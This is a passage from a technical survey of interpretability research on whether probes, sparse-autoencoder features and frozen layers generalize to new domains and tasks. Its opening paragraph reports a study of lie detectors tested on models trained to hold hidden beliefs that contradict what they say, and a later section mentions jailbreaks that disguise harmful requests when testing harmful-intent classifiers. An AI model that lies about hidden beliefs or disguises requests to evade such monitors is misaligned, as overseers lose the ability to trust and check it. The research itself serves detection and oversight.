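Nearly all of these experiments prompt the model to lie, either directly or by giving it a role that calls for lying. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared such prompted lies with lies from 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. On prompted lies, four detectors, two of them activation probes, improved with model capability across 31 open models. On the trained models, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning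 still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that success came from Cooney's method of verifying the hidden beliefs, which favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning.

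## Whether features found without labels carry over to new domains

All the probes discussed so far depend on labelled examples, and many of their failures in new domains come from something those examples had in common. Several research groups have therefore looked for features without labels, mainly with sparse autoencoders, hoping to find the model's own concepts instead of the quirks of one dataset.

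### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations by way of a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. From the activations h at one layer, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training runs over a large amount of text and minimises

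‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises errors in the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with only a few of them. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues propose a gated variant of the autoencoder with a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

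Most of the studies below use ready-made dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). One dictionary has about 131,000 features, and an average of 114 are active on each token. Each feature has a threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. The training penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

A dictionary is trained without labels, so it can't absorb the quirks of a particular labelled dataset. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that they expected this to help in new domains because a classifier built on one or a few features should capture only the most important concepts. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it has more room to exploit coincidences in its training data.

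However, the labels come back in when a researcher chooses which features to use, so aliasing is still possible.

### Answerability in Gemma 2

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features found without labels carry over to new domains. They used answerability, or whether the model has what it needs to answer a question, because it takes different forms in different domains.

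| Dataset | What an unanswerable item looks like | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer | 1,800 |
| IDK | "Where was the arrest?" after a passage that mentions an arrest but no place | 484 |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question with the passage from a similar item | 2,000 |
| Equations | n × t, when only n and u have values | 2,000 |
| Celebrities | The age of an actor whose name is invented | 600 |

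The researchers ran 2,000 SQuAD questions through the model, half of them answerable, and recorded each feature's value on the last token. For every feature, they fitted a slope and an offset to predict answerability. They kept the features that predicted best and applied them unchanged to the other datasets. For comparison, they fitted linear probes on the same 2,000 questions.

On SQuAD itself, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probes about 0.9. On the other datasets, whether the features or the probes did better depended on the domain. Several features and the probe did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. On celebrities, the probe did badly while some features did fairly well, and on BoolQ the features did badly. The published abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the features' performance as ranging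 from almost random to better than the probes.

These accuracies use a cut-off fitted on SQuAD, so some features may have failed in new domains because their values shifted, and they may still be partly informative there.

Heindrich and colleagues tried several remedies. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature in the other domains. Choosing features on BoolQ instead made the results considerably worse, perhaps because its unanswerable questions were all made the same way. Rewording the prompt around the SQuAD questions made little difference. The linear probes were also unreliable. Ten probes fitted on different random samples of SQuAD had similar directions, but their accuracy in the other domains varied widely.

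When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with an accuracy above 80% every time. Luck doesn't explain this, because with 500 test items the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 60%. At layer 20, the search on SQuAD had not selected the features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities. They conclude that good features exist and that the standard search misses them.

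Separate searches show that answerability is decodable in each of the five domains, but they don't establish that any feature encodes answerability in general. For example, a feature that responds to famous names would do well on the celebrity questions and have nothing to do with equations. The search on SQuAD didn't produce a feature that works in all five domains.

### Comparisons with linear probes under domain shift

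Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two methods on a much wider range of concepts. They collected 113 labelled datasets, from grammaticality to the sport an athlete plays, and built classifiers on the Gemma-2-9B features that differed most between each dataset's two classes. They then added these classifiers to a set of standard methods and chose whichever method did best on validation data. When training data was plentiful and balanced, the chosen method scored slightly lower than when they chose from the standard methods alone.

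Kantamneni and colleagues also had test data from a changed domain for eight datasets. The language changed in three of them. In three more, the names had altered formatting or belonged to cartoon characters instead of historical figures. The last two were harder versions of existing tests of grammar and entailment. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better overall than classifiers built on features, and they examined three of the worst cases to look for the reason.

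They first suspected that some of the chosen features followed coincidences in the training data. They had a language model rank the top eight features for each task by relevance, using descriptions of the features, and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the domain changed. On the third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that all eight features were needed.

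The features themselves were the larger problem. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. Its label doesn't mention English, so a reader would have expected it to work in other languages too. Heindrich and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and others in which features for detecting bioweapon questions sometimes carried over well across languages.

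Smith and colleagues studied one concept, harmful intent in a user's request, in more detail. They fitted classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, some of them rewritten. Four jailbreaks disguised harmful requests, and two other changes turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The new domain used different source datasets, two unseen jailbreaks, and two unseen changes that made requests harmless, such as asking for synonyms.

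A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on prompts from a new domain. The best single feature found without labels could not fit the training data. Classifiers on about 20 such features fitted it almost perfectly but did clearly worse in the new domain. The team had predicted the opposite.

The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because it also benefited from what the team learned by inspecting the dictionary's features. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other differences between the classes before fitting anything. They think they could probably have found the differences another way, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar ones with ordinary probes.

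The two teams' results also depend on which baseline is fair. Bricken and colleagues reported that features did slightly better when a classifier used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this on 60 datasets and found that feature classifiers won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the linear probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

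### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A dictionary replaces a model's activations with a simpler description. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in small transformers that such a description can closely match the model on familiar data and still be wrong about how it generalizes (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023).

Their main task was to close brackets correctly. In "( [ ] {", for instance, the only closing bracket allowed next is "}". They trained two-layer models on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and tested them on three kinds of new sequence. Some repeated an opening and closing pattern from the training data but with different bracket types, some had new patterns, and some had deeper nesting. The models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time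 on deeper nesting.

The models seem to work in two steps. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. To do this, the second layer compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key), and attends most to the positions where the two match best.

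Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways and ran each simplified model on the same tests:

- They kept only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training sequences.
- They replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster, again computed from training sequences.
- They left the keys and queries alone but made the model attend to the best match only.

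The simplified model, with four directions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, where the original was almost perfect, their predictions differed considerably. Clustering had the same effect. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could handle, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

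Attending only to the best match led to the opposite mistake, overstating how well the model generalizes. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. At those depths, the original often attends to the right bracket but also to others, which can make its answer wrong, and the simplification removes this extra attention.

The reduced keys and queries kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a property may matter for generalization even if it accounts for little of the variation in familiar data. In larger models trained on Java code, simplified attention also matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component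 lowered agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no such gap.

These models are small by current standards, and none of the simplifications was a sparse autoencoder. But Smith and colleagues report a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2. They compared linear probes fitted on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations with probes fitted on the original activations. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly in the new domain. Using it lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 in the new domain, a drop about 27 times as large.

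### Whether the model or the dictionary has failed

It is tempting to conclude from the living-room feature that Gemma encodes living rooms separately in English and French. A toy calculation shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a sentence's activations are the sum of a direction for its subject and a direction for its language, all at right angles and of length 1. The subject is then encoded identically in every language. A dictionary can describe this layer perfectly in two ways:

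- With separate features for subjects and languages, each sentence activates two features at strength 1, for a total of 2.
- With a feature for each combination, such as "living room in English", each sentence activates one feature at strength √2, or about 1.41.

The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents a subject in a particular language than when separate features represent the subject and the language, whether the penalty adds up feature strengths or counts active features. But covering 1,000 subjects in 10 languages takes 10,000 combined features and only 1,010 separate ones, so a small dictionary may not have room for the combined features. This is one way a feature can split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

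The feature for living rooms in English would respond to different sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Value before the threshold |
|---|---|
| Living room, English | 1.41 |
| Kitchen, English | 0.71 |
| Living room, French | 0.71 |
| Kitchen, French | 0 |

The feature needs a threshold above 0.71 to avoid activating on English kitchens, but that threshold also stops it from activating on French living rooms. A linear probe fitted on English living rooms and kitchens works perfectly in French, because language cancels out as colour did for the squares and circles. In this example the model's representation is fully domain-general, and the failure comes entirely from the dictionary.

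Real activations are messier than the toy model's, and Heindrich and colleagues offer splitting only as a possible explanation for their results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to average scores, but they measured this on familiar data, where the toy model also predicts no loss.

How well the features carry over also depends on the text used to train the dictionary. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, without any conversations with the chat model. Smith and colleagues trained them further on such conversations, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new dictionaries on conversations from scratch worked about as well. Since the model was the same throughout, that half of the gap can't be due to how the model encodes harmful intent.

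The team considers several explanations for the other half. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or learn them imprecisely, or it may represent coincidences in the data as cleanly as the real signal. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. The team guesses that the cause is a mixture of these. The linear probe's score of 0.999 does show, however, that the layer contains a direction that works in this new domain.

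Work published in 2026 mostly adds to the doubts about dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. In the conference version, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Reproducing activations well is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses.

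A readable description of a feature is also weak evidence that the feature will carry over to new domains. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied the usual quality measures to feature dictionaries for Pythia language models and for versions of those models with random weights, and the scores were similar in many settings. The random networks' features presumably reflect regularities in the text.

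*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) criticizes both probes and autoencoders. Its training data combines feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and its test data combines feature 1 with feature 3. Generalizing to this new combination becomes difficult when a layer has more features than activations. Suppose three features share two activations, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A probe for feature 1, fitted on the difference between the two training combinations, gives the new combination a score of exactly zero, so it cannot determine whether feature 1 is present.

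Sparse coding, an older method, runs a new search for each input to find the smallest set of features that reproduces it. In this example it would find the right answer, because features 1 and 3 are the only pair that can produce the new activations with positive strengths. In the paper's tests, sparse coding recovered the underlying features but autoencoders did not. If this holds for language models, some failures in new domains come from how researchers compute the features, and better methods could prevent them.

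### Replies from defenders of the method

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks objected that classifiers built on a few features don't test how well a dictionary describes a model. Even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might give classifiers no advantage in a new domain. He thinks the experiments instead test the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for this claim were never strong. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might help a classifier only slightly.

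Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, keeping the relevant ones and removing those that track a known spurious correlation. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features without labelled data that isolated gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The pruning by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to the test he proposes, and it helped only a little. Yoo and Skapars applied the same idea to deception by choosing principal components based on their descriptions.

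One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that misses it when a linear probe finds it has a real weakness. A slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

Another participant questioned whether the labels capture the right concepts. The model may have its own notion of harmful intent that matches the benchmark's definition in 98% of cases. A feature that captured this notion exactly would score lower on the benchmark than a linear probe, because the probe is fitted to the benchmark's definition, but the feature might still predict the model's behaviour better. The participant suggested testing features on how well they predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses after reading part of a request.

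## Reusing a network's layers on a second task

To find out whether a representation is task-general, researchers freeze a network's layers and train new layers on top of them for a different task. The tests described so far keep the concept fixed and change the kind of input instead.

### The frozen-layer experiment

Yosinski and colleagues designed the standard version in 2014, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five steps:

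1. Divide the classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each.
2. Train one eight-layer image network on A and another on B.
3. Copy the first n layers of the A network into a new network and freeze them. Give the other layers random weights and train them on B.
4. Compare the new network's accuracy on B with that of the network trained on B from the start, which was 62.5%.
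5. Repeat this for every n from 1 to 7, and in the other direction, from B to A.

If the new network does as well as the original B network, the copied layers are as useful for B as layers learned on B. If it does worse, the copied layers may be specific to A, or copying may have broken a dependence between layers. Neighbouring layers change together in ordinary training, so layer 4 may come to rely on details of layer 3 in ways it can't relearn when layer 3 is frozen and layer 4 restarts from random weights. Yosinski and colleagues call this dependence fragile co-adaptation. Losing it reduces accuracy even when the task stays the same.

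They measured this loss with a control network, which copies and freezes the first n layers of the B network and retrains the rest on B. Its layers can't be specific to the wrong task, so any loss must come from splitting the network. The total loss then has two parts:

total loss = (original − same-task copy) + (same-task copy − transfer copy)

For example, if the original scores 62%, the same-task copy 57% and the transfer copy 55%, then the transfer copy has lost 7 points, 5 from broken co-adaptation and 2 from specificity. This calculation is valid only if co-adaptation is equally hard to relearn on both tasks, which is plausible when A and B are random halves of the same collection.

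| Layers frozen | Same-task copy | Transfer copy | Main cause of the transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None needed |
| First 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Lost co-adaptation |
| First 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Lost co-adaptation |
| First 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Clear loss | Specificity |

Without the control, the losses at layers 4 and 5 would have looked like evidence that the network's middle layers are specific to its task. When Yosinski and colleagues also trained the copied layers, the same-task copies recovered full accuracy, which supports their explanation.

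Transfer copies with all layers fine-tuned on B outperformed networks trained on B from the start by 1.6 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because same-task copies trained for just as long did not improve in the same way. Fine-tuning changes the copied layers, so the gain is weaker evidence about the original layers.

Dividing the classes at random makes A and B similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, from tabby to cheetah, so each half gets six or seven of them, and a cat detector learned on one half is useful on the other. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 of natural things in the other. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random division.

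Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers with random weights. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more, so even layers learned on a distant task were better than random ones. But the network with three random layers failed to converge in training. They note that other settings might have worked much better, so its near-chance score doesn't prove that random layers destroy the information needed for the task.

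### Similarity measures as a substitute

Every transfer result requires training another network, which took about nine and a half days on 2014 hardware. Comparing the layers of existing networks directly would be much faster. The reasoning is that if one representation suits many tasks, networks trained separately on those tasks should all learn something like it.

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, tested this on a family of physics problems. Each network had four hidden layers and learned to compute the electric potential at any point in a square from that point's coordinates. The square contained a small region of charge, and moving the charge sideways created a new task with the same inputs.

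Their similarity measure, SVCCA, looks for a direction in each of two layers such that activations along the two are as strongly correlated as possible. It then looks for the next such pair, and so on. The sum of the correlations, ρ, is roughly the number of dimensions that the layers share. For each position of the charge, Magill and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts, and defined

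specificity = average of |ρ_same − ρ_different| / ρ_same

Here ρ_same is the average similarity between networks trained on the same position, and ρ_different is the average similarity between networks trained on positions a given distance apart. The formula averages over those distances. The same-position comparison, like the same-task copy, shows how much layers differ for reasons unrelated to the task.

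In networks with 20 neurons per layer, the first two layers were general, and the third and fourth were increasingly specific. Magill and colleagues then ran the frozen-layer experiment for one pair of positions and divided the transfer copy's error by the same-task copy's error. The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, which they count as general within the uncertainty, and about 100,000 for the fourth. As they widened the network from 8 to 16 neurons per layer, the third layer's ratio fell from about 64 to 18, and its specificity measured with SVCCA fell from about 5% to 2%. Once the original networks were trained, the similarity calculations took 15 minutes, while the transfer tests took hundreds of hours.

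The two methods agree on which layers are more specific, but the similarity measure is a poor guide to how much performance will suffer. A specificity of only 5% corresponded to an error 64 times as large. The tasks also differed only in the position of a charge. The similarity analysis did reveal some of the first layer's content, which a transfer score can't do. The layer's main components encoded a point's position and its relation to the walls, corners and centre of the square.

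In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give reasons for caution about similarity measures in general. They study networks that compute ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ produces the hidden activations and W₂ reads them out. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the outputs. In one of their examples, the activations form the outline of an elephant while the network solves its task perfectly. Two networks can also have the same hidden activations but different outputs, because their readouts differ.

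The most widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can mislead in both directions. For two layers' activations X and Y on the same inputs, with averages subtracted,

CKA = ‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Let a layer encode two unrelated properties as (h₁, h₂), with equal variance. Stretching the first number to give (10h₁, h₂) loses nothing, since a new readout can undo it, but CKA between the two versions is only 0.71. Deleting the second number from the stretched layer leaves (10h₁, 0), and CKA between the layers before and after the deletion is above 0.999. Any task that depends on the second property would now fail.

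Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of the components before CKA, a similarity measure, showed a larger difference from the original layer than it did between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

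A measure related to SVCCA had the opposite problem. It rated layer 7 of one such copy as more different from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own copy. Ding and colleagues got more consistent results from an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

Similarity is still useful for choosing what to test. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) wanted to predict which pairs of models would work well together. For each input, they listed the ten most similar inputs according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. They combined this overlap with an estimate of how much agreement the models' training methods allow.

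Across 72 pairs of an image model and a language model, the resulting score correlated at about 0.9 with how well the pair could match pictures to captions after further training. CKA's correlation was 0.63 on one dataset and 0.68 on the other. For 392 mergers of fine-tuned image models, the correlation was 0.70 for the score and 0.25 for CKA. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation, so an engineer would still have to test the merged models. Another limitation is that the score predicts whether two models are compatible, rather than whether one layer is useful for a particular task.

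### Which layers of language models transfer best

Researchers studying language models usually leave out the retrained upper layers. They turn each text into a list of numbers from one frozen layer, then fit a probe on those numbers or use them to compare texts directly. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, did this for every layer of several models, including Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer becomes too specialised for the model's training objective, such as predicting the next token.

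This differs from the 2014 pattern, in which the earliest layers transferred best, because the tests measure different things. Yosinski and colleagues trained up to seven new layers above the frozen ones, so an early layer only had to preserve the information the new layers needed. A linear probe can't do that much processing, so the frozen layer has to contain the information in a nearly usable form. Early layers do badly on this test because the model has not yet computed much. In both tests, layers near the output are more closely tied to the original task.

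The advantage of the middle layers may be smaller than this suggests, because picking the best of many layers by their test scores inflates the result. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) also tested a fixed depth, using linear probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Probing the residual stream 60% of the way through the model instead of at the final layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about half a point on average.

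Odonnat and colleagues gained more by taking the activations from a different place within the layer. Each of these models rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the layer's MLP. Probes on the rescaled activations at 60% depth beat probes on the final residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Rescaling adds no information, so most of the extra gain probably comes from making the existing information easier for a linear probe to use. They chose this location after seeing results on the same tasks, so it might do less well on new ones.

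For image models, the best place to probe depended on how far the new task was from the original training data. Across 18 datasets, probing another location offered larger gains when probes on the final layer performed worse (a rank correlation of 0.87). For probes fitted on clean photographs, the best layer moved earlier in the network as the test photographs became more corrupted.

Skean and colleagues found that in most image models, performance improved all the way to the final layer, but they tested the models on ImageNet, whose photographs are close to what such models see in training. The training objective also matters. Their one image model that learned by predicting the next patch of a picture performed best in its middle layers, as the language models did. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) also finds that the pretraining objective influences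 which layers contain the information needed for new tasks.

Co-adaptation also appears in recent language models. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares two versions of an encoder, a model that turns text into activations for other programs to use. One version spent part of its training predicting the next word, and the other only filled in hidden words. Copying the first version's low layers into the second produced worse representations than either original version. Both sets of low layers worked well with the upper layers they were trained with, so the hybrid's failure doesn't mean that either set was specific to one task.

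### Interpreting success and failure

A layer can pass the frozen-layer test without encoding any concept. If the first layer of an image network output the photograph unchanged, the seven trainable layers above it would still receive the whole photograph, so the first layer would transfer to every visual task. The first layer in the 2014 networks mostly detected edges and patches of colour, which preserve much of a picture, and this may partly explain why it transferred nearly perfectly.

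Success with a linear probe on a late layer is more informative, but it still doesn't identify which concept the layer encodes. If a layer learned from animal photographs helps to tell boats from lorries, it might encode shape, texture, or just the blue of the water behind the boats. A researcher would need labelled data that separates these possibilities, as with the aliased labels of a truth probe.

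Failure is harder to interpret, since a network can do badly on a new task for reasons unrelated to the frozen layers, such as a lack of data. Yosinski and colleagues trained their network from scratch, with no copied layers, on all 1,000 classes using different amounts of data. Its accuracy was 55% with up to 1,300 photographs per class, 38% with 250, and only 0.1%, which is chance, with 100. Someone who ran a transfer test with 100 photographs per class could easily blame the copied layers for a failure caused by too little data. To avoid this mistake, they can compare the transfer copy with a network trained on the same amount of data for the second task.

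Training settings can also distort the comparison. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) describes an early claim that a frozen GPT-2 could match a fine-tuned one on other tasks. Other researchers then tried a range of learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step, and found that the claim held in fewer cases.

There may also be too few layers left to train. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports an experiment on a model with 28 language layers. Training only the last five on a series of new tasks achieved little, while training only the first 23 worked about as well as training all 28. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of the last five layers, but the first 23 may also have lacked information that the new tasks required. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Fitting a probe for each new task on the output of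 layer 23 would help, because a good score would show that the information was already there.

Even a well-controlled transfer result applies only to the network tested. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compares 16 image architectures on 12 other datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had more useful frozen features, but some training techniques that raised ImageNet accuracy made the second-to-last layer's features much less useful on the other datasets. Developers who change how they train a model therefore can't assume that an earlier transfer result still holds, even if the new version does better on the original task.

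The result also covers only the second tasks that researchers tried. For example, a network trained to treat a photograph and its mirror image alike may transfer well to sorting animals, vehicles and plants, but it would be a poor basis for telling a left-turn sign from a right-turn sign because it learned to discard the difference. Fine-tuning might restore the distinction, but the layer would still have failed at the task while frozen.

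## Whether training on many tasks produces general representations

A network's training history might support a wider claim than a frozen-layer test can. A network trained on many tasks may have had to encode what those tasks have in common, and that encoding should also work for similar tasks that nobody has tried.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a network has to answer questions about 5,000 cities, such as how far apart two of them are or whether one lies north of the other. It could memorise an answer for every pair, about 12.5 million distances and as many directions. It could instead encode two coordinates for each city, which takes only 10,000 numbers and is enough to answer both kinds of question. A network that encodes positions could then learn to compute the area of a triangle between three cities without learning anything new about where they are.

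The argument has two premises, coverage and sharing. Coverage means that the tasks together depend on every underlying variable. If all the questions were about north and south, the network would not need to encode longitude. Sharing means that something in training favours one encoding for all the tasks over a separate one for each. Limited capacity can do this, since a small network cannot store 12.5 million distances. A large network might be able to, so the argument would then need some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights.

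### A proof for classification tasks

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a version of this argument and tests it on small networks. Each trial had a hidden point with D coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of 20 time steps, the network received a noisy copy of the point, scrambled by a separate fixed network with random weights. At the end, it had to report which side of each line in a set the point was on (or each plane, if D was greater than 2). The main experiments used a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from one time step to the next.

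The proof concerns a network that gives the correct probability for every answer. The best estimate of the point after t observations is their average before scrambling, μ. Let c_i be the direction at right angles to line i, with length 1, and b_i the line's offset, so that the signed distance from the line to μ is k_i = c_i · μ − b_i. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the correct probability of a yes is

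p_i = Φ(k_i √t / σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The probability therefore reveals how far μ is from the line as well as which side it is on. Distances from enough lines determine a position, much as distances from several masts determine the position of a phone.

For example, suppose a network is trained to judge whether each of two coordinates is above zero. With σ = 0.2 and four observations, σ/√t is 0.1. If the network gives probabilities of 0.977 and 0.159, the estimated signed distances from zero are 0.2 and −0.1, so μ = (0.2, −0.1). This estimate is enough to calculate that the sum of the two coordinates is above zero with a probability of 0.76, even though the network was not trained on that question.

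The theorem guarantees that the network's activations encode μ under these conditions:

- The network's probabilities are correct.
- There are at least as many tasks as coordinates.
- The directions c_i span the whole space. Twenty-four questions about the sum of two coordinates would not reveal either coordinate.
- The observations contain some noise. Without noise, every correct probability is 0 or 1 and carries no information about distance.

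The encoding is also approximately linear, because the network computes its outputs by applying a logistic function to a linear readout of the activations, and the logistic function has nearly the same shape as Φ.

The guarantee requires correct probabilities, which is a demanding condition because a network can get every answer right with badly judged confidence. Vafidis and colleagues show that the resulting error in μ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, provided that the errors on different tasks are independent and average zero. Errors caused by a shortcut common to all the tasks would not be independent.

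### Decoding the hidden point in new regions

To test the theory with two coordinates, Vafidis and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear decoder, a probe that predicts numbers instead of classes, on points from three quadrants of the square. On the fourth quadrant, the decoder's median r², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains, was 0.96. A decoder fitted on all four quadrants reached 0.97. By their formula, the noise left after 20 observations would limit even a perfect estimate to about 0.976.

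Both figures rose with the number of tasks, and the gap between them narrowed. In experiments with more coordinates, decoders did badly in held-out regions when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. Small transformers were almost perfect once there were as many tasks as coordinates, while recurrent networks improved more gradually. Noisier training also helped, and networks trained on 3 tasks with extra noise could match networks trained on 12.

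As in the cross-condition tests, the held-out region was new only to the decoder. Vafidis and colleagues came closer to testing the network itself in another experiment. They trained networks on points whose two coordinates were strongly correlated, so parts of the square almost never appeared, and then tested them on the whole square. The decoders still worked well at a correlation of 0.97 but got much worse at 1, where the coordinates are aliased in the training data and adding tasks cannot separate them.

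### Tasks performed one at a time

In these experiments, the network answered all the questions on every trial. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on two tasks, with a cue indicating which one to perform. The network had to decide either whether the first coordinate was larger than the second or whether their sum was above zero. The two questions together determine the point, so the coverage premise holds. But the network learned a separate solution for each question in its own region of activation space, so the sharing premise failed, and a decoder could not recover the point.

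This could matter for language models, because a prompt often asks for one thing at a time. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that language-model pretraining fits their theory because it rewards correct probabilities, but they leave testing this to later work.

Networks can learn shared representations even when a cue selects the task. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) combined four logical, four sensory and four motor rules into 64 tasks, such as pressing a button with a particular finger if both stimuli are red. Networks trained only on single rules had higher abstraction scores than untrained networks. The trained networks were 31.5% accurate on the 64 tasks, none of which they had practised, compared with 23.3% for the untrained networks and 25% for guessing.

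That is a small gain. When the early training also included pairs of rules, the abstraction score and the accuracy on new tasks rose together, but both improve during training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The rules also recur from task to task, which may explain why these networks shared more between tasks than the cued network did. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that cued training can be efficient when the solution to one task is part of the solution to another.

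### Seven tasks on one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested whether tasks that share only an underlying map lead to similar representations. The map contained 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number, and the models never received the cities' coordinates. Small six-layer transformers learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The other tasks were to compute a compass direction, an angle, the area of a triangle, and a perimeter, and to determine whether one city lies inside the outline of several others and whether two line segments cross.

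Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, depending on the task. Training on distance produced thread-like shapes in the activations, training on angle produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass direction produced separate clusters. CKA, the similarity measure from the discussion of frozen layers, was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different tasks. Yet linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from every single-task model except the one trained on crossing segments, which failed to learn its task.

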